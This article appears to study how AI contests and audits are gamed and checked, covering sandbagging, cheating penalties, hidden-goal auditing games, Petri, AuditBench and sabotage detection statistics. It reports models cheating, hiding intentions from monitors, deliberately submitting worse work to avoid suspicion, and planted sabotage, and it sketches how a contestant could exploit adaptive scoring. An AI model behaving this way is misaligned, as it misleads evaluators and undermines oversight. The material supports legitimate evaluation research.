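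Seeding can give a contestant a reason to lose on purpose. Suppose a contestant would have a 40% chance of beating its next opponent if it won its group, but a 70% chance if it came second. It would then be more likely to advance if it lost its last group match and finished second. Handicaps based on earlier scores and prizes for the greatest improvement can also reward poor early results. A developer may also hold back its best methods if rivals can study them between rounds, as they could in the Nova tournaments.

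A contestant could also game a test that adapts to its failures by deliberately failing a question on a topic it knows well. Under LivingArena's scoring, a contestant that fails one history question loses a point and the challenger gains one, so the contestant loses 2 points relative to the challenger. If the challenger then asks two more history questions instead of two that would have exposed a real weakness, the contestant gains 4 points relative to the challenger. LivingArena's answerers can hardly plan this because they see only the question, but a contestant that knew the rules and remembered earlier rounds could.

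There is little evidence of models sandbagging to win contests. Højmark and colleagues mention a related case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model lowered its own score strategically, but to hide its cheating rather than to gain an advantage in a later round.

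### What the countermeasures cost

Requiring **frozen versions** stops developers from entering one model and releasing another, or from tuning a model between matches. It also stops them from fixing ordinary bugs, and a long contest may rank models that nobody uses any more. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the organiser still has to trust the developer not to change it.

Publishing the number of entries lets readers discount a lucky score. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions and their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a reader could subtract 20 points from the best score. But the versions may differ in quality, and then 20 points would be too much. Developers may also move their early tests, which give them useful feedback, from the platform to private copies of the contest, where they aren't counted.

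**Averaging several rounds** reduces the effect of luck and means that an early defeat lowers the final score. With four equally long, independent rounds, the standard deviation of a score falls from 10 points to 5, and the amount luck adds to the best of ten entries falls from 15 points to about 8. The organiser has to pay for four times as many matches.

**Hidden test items** are harder to train on, which is why Gray Swan keeps its own private, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A developer that runs its own model also still receives every question the organiser sends to it. Singh and colleagues note that such developers could collect all the Arena prompts sent to their models, while those relying on another company's servers often had to request access to 20% of the data.

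Penalties work only if the organiser catches enough cheating. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point and the organiser detects 20% of attempts. Contestants gain on average by cheating unless the penalty is at least 4 points. If the organiser also wrongly accuses honest contestants on 5% of tasks, a 4-point penalty makes them lose an average of 0.2 points per task. AISI used a model to look for cheating and warns that it may have missed some cases. The US standards agency, NIST, had people confirm every case it reported, which reduces false accusations but takes time.

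Developers will probably respond to penalties more reliably than models do. Training a model with penalties can even backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions once a monitor's findings affected their reward.

An easier way to reduce cheating is to warn the agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, so an organiser needs to give them early.

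An organiser can also give contestants points for correctly reporting a broken test, so that being honest no longer means failing. Contestants might then dispute sound tests that they can't pass, and someone would have to check each complaint.

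## How can an AI-run evaluation be checked?

Organisers can test an AI evaluator by planting a known flaw in some models or outputs and leaving others sound. They then count how often the evaluator finds the flaw and how often it flags a sound model or output. They need both counts because an evaluator that flags everything will find every planted flaw.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested critic models on code with known bugs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). People inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes, so the researchers could compare a critic's reports with the record. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

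The same method would work on the judges in LivingArena. An organiser could replace the reference answers to 100 sound questions with wrong ones and count how many the judges accept.

### Games with a hidden goal

In March 2025, a team at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the reward model that rates answers during training. Four other teams received the model and some of its training data and had to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

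People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start again from the same point with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can repeat the game and measure how much each tool helps. In July 2025, Anthropic reported results for three such agents:

- An investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.
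- A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it.
- A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It did so by collecting many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to read.

Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal model to develop the investigator, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

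### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, lets other researchers run this kind of search. An auditor model receives a short instruction describing a situation to create. It then talks to the model under test, called the target, while playing the user and simulating any tools. Judge models score each conversation for behaviours such as deception and pass the most worrying ones to people. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which has 181 instructions. Anthropic ran each instruction with two auditor models from different companies and had three judges score every conversation, which gave 1,086 scores per target.

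Targets often recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic therefore rewrote the instructions to be more realistic and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But the temptations also became less conspicuous and some targets missed them, so a low rate of misconduct may be partly due to targets not noticing the opportunity.

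Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies can regard the results as neutral.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's internal version of Petri could detect a model working against its developer. They ran it on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work and two of which were harmless. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to sort the models using Petri's results and got all five right. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

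The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations but didn't show up in the averages. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 conversations from 1 to 10, and ten of them score 10 instead of 2 because they contain open sabotage. That raises the average by only 0.04. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which suggests that organisers should look at the worst cases as well as the averages. This was an easy test, though, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their actions.

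### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of planted faults by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models less likely to admit the behaviour. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right.

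| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri's findings | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that tries many text-completion prompts | 58.0% |

Petri's findings changed what the agent looked for. With them, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but a bias towards animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. It also asked the target about a third as many questions of its own. When the planted behaviour was growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook it for flattery, even though Petri's summaries described it directly.

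The agents' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

None of these figures accounts for false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent was instructed to find one and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Researchers can therefore use AuditBench to compare tools, but an agent that does well on it might also accuse a harmless model.

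### Catching a model that underperforms

The UK's AI Security Institute included harmless models in its own auditing game, and the investigators made most of their errors on those models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Because the investigators were people, the results show how hard it is to detect sandbagging but don't measure how well AI evaluators do it.

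The investigators spent 160 hours reading answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. They missed a sandbagger, a model that deliberately underperforms, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. When the rules also allowed them to train the models, they got two right.

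The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. An organiser who only wants to know what a contestant can do doesn't need that proof. But contest organisers rarely have the access needed to retrain a company's model.

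Asking models directly whether they sandbagged can also produce false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), ordinary models answered 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to six, while three other models made no false admissions. Taylor and colleagues built their sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B, so an admission from one of them would be weak evidence of sandbagging unless the original model answered the same question differently.

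### When faults are rare

The newest of these studies tested models from late 2026. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out ten experiments honestly, then produce 12 sabotaged versions with 33 planted flaws. People with AI assistance and 90 minutes to examine each record fully identified 17.4% of the flaws on average. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% and GPT-6 Astra 25.8%, although neither could run experiments to check suspected flaws. The two models were probably better than the people, but chance could explain the difference. Thirteen of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any person or model.

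The human auditors also estimated the probability that each record was sabotaged. If an organiser had flagged every record with an estimate of at least 54%, it would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. That might be tolerable when about half the records are sabotaged, as in this experiment. But if only 100 of 10,000 records were sabotaged, the organiser would, at the same rates, flag 51 sabotaged records and 3,069 honest ones, so only 1.6% of the flags would be correct.

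When organisers look for cheating or invalid questions and these faults are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines whether a flag is worth following up.

### Thirteen out of twenty

Most of these experiments used few planted faults. If an evaluator finds 13 out of 20, its observed detection rate is 65%, but its true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a plausible range. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of faults and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

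(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If an evaluator catches 13 of 20 faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so it may miss more than half of all such faults or fewer than a fifth.

| Result | Observed rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 faults found | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| 130 of 200 faults found | 65% | 58% to 71% |
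| Anthropic's third agent: 7 of 10 behaviours found | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Bowman with Petri: 3 of 3 saboteurs found | 100% | 44% to 100% |
| Bowman with Petri: 0 of 2 harmless models accused | 0% | 0% to 66% |

Bowman's perfect score is therefore compatible with an audit that misses half of all saboteurs and accuses half of all harmless models.

Repeating the audit on the same faults doesn't solve this problem. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, enough to measure success on its own models precisely. But those runs cover only 14 behaviours, and a fifteenth could be much easier or harder to find. Shenoy and colleagues' 33 flaws all came from one researcher, who may have favoured certain tricks.

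### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method affects detection. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with tools that examine a model's internal activity.

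The tools' success varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data than when they had added them afterwards. Natural faults are more likely to come from the original training data, so tests that add quirks afterwards may overstate how well the tools work.

Planting a fault can also make it unrealistically hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damaged a model's other abilities. In one published set of models, the quality of ordinary conversation fell to 85.7% of the original model's. When the researchers planted the same behaviours with less damage, one detection tool tended to work better on the models that had recovered most. So an organiser can't assume that the real detection rate is lower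 than the measured one.

Whoever hides a fault deliberately can choose the kind that auditors miss. The saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study rated how easy each attack would be to catch. In the two attacks rated hardest to catch, no person or model even partially identified a flaw.

An organiser can rely less on one kind of fault by planting several kinds in different ways and adding real ones from earlier rounds. McAleese and colleagues also tested their critics on ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes, and people preferred the critics' reports to human ones in 63% of cases. Real faults are also a biased sample, because an organiser can only reuse those somebody has already noticed.

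### Comparing a ranking with other rankings

Planted faults test individual verdicts, but to check a whole ranking, researchers usually compare it with one from another source. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ranked 15 models through debates judged by a committee of models and reported a 92.14% correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena. For nine of those models, the correlation was 91.67% with the debates and 86.67% when the committee saw only the first answers.

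These are Spearman rank correlations. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With nine models, swapping two adjacent models in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.017. The improvement from adding debates equals about three such swaps, which is weak evidence that debates help.

Chen and colleagues compared LivingArena's ranking of ten newer models with several other rankings and found much less agreement. They also ran Auto-Arena's procedure on the same ten models. The last row of the table is derived from their published rankings. The plausible ranges are approximate, calculated as if the models were a random sample.

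| Rankings compared | Models | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena and Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 15 | 0.921 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| LivingArena and Chatbot Arena | 10 | 0.406 | −0.30 to 0.82 |
| LivingArena and MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.314 | −0.67 to 0.90 |
| LivingArena and Auto-Arena | 10 | −0.018 | −0.64 to 0.62 |
| Auto-Arena and Chatbot Arena, 2026 | 10 | 0.32 | −0.39 to 0.79 |

Auto-Arena's agreement with human votes evidently fell from 0.92 to 0.32 when the models changed, probably because the newer models are closer in rating and so harder to rank. The 2024 group ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, while the ten newer models were within 65 points of one another on Chatbot Arena, so voters should prefer the highest-rated model to the lowest-rated only about 59% of the time.

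### A different ability or a bad measure?

Chen and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the fact that LivingArena also tests whether a model can write good questions. If that were the reason, a ranking by answering accuracy alone should agree better with the other measures. In their results it agrees less well, with correlations of about 0.16 with Chatbot Arena and 0.03 with MMLU-Pro.

LivingArena could still be measuring a different ability, because its challengers target each opponent's weak points, and one serious gap lowers a model's score more than it would in a broad exam. Or the judges could be accepting bad questions and marking right answers wrong. Either explanation would produce a low correlation.

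A third possible explanation for the disagreement is chance, which repeating the contests can rule out. Two noisy rankings will disagree even if they measure the same thing. If the contests' correlations with their own reruns are *r*₁ and *r*₂, two contests that measure the same ability should correlate at about √(*r*₁ × *r*₂). With values of 0.9 and 0.4, that is only 0.6. LivingArena's ranking is very repeatable. In a second tournament with the usual instructions, only the bottom two models switched places, and the correlation was 0.988. A larger tournament with 18 models and five judges correlated at 0.964 with the original on the seven models they shared. Noise in LivingArena therefore explains little of the disagreement, although Chen and colleagues report no rerun of Auto-Arena on the ten models.

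Repeating the evaluation can't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a judge with a consistent bias will make the same mistakes in every run. Experts would have to check the questions and the marking, preferably without knowing which models were involved. The 360 or so recorded failures are the best place to start, because they account for most of the difference between contestants. If experts checked 100 of them and found 5 that were the judges' fault, the true share would probably be between 2% and 11%. If they found 40, the ranking would largely reflect the judges' errors. The experts should also sample the answers marked correct and the rejected questions, because mistakes there affect the scores too.

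Even sound questions may not measure anything useful, so an organiser should also test whether the ranking predicts later results. LivingArena has some evidence of this kind. Models' patterns of errors across subjects in the first two games had a correlation of 0.812 with their patterns in the last two, but the same judges marked both halves. LivingArena ranks GPT-5.5 first and Claude Opus 4.7 seventh, while Chatbot Arena ranks them fifth and second. For an independent test, an organiser could collect problems written after the contest, have a program check the solutions, and see which ranking comes closer to the results. If LivingArena's ranking predicted results that Chatbot Arena and MMLU-Pro missed, its low correlations with them would be a reason to use it alongside them.
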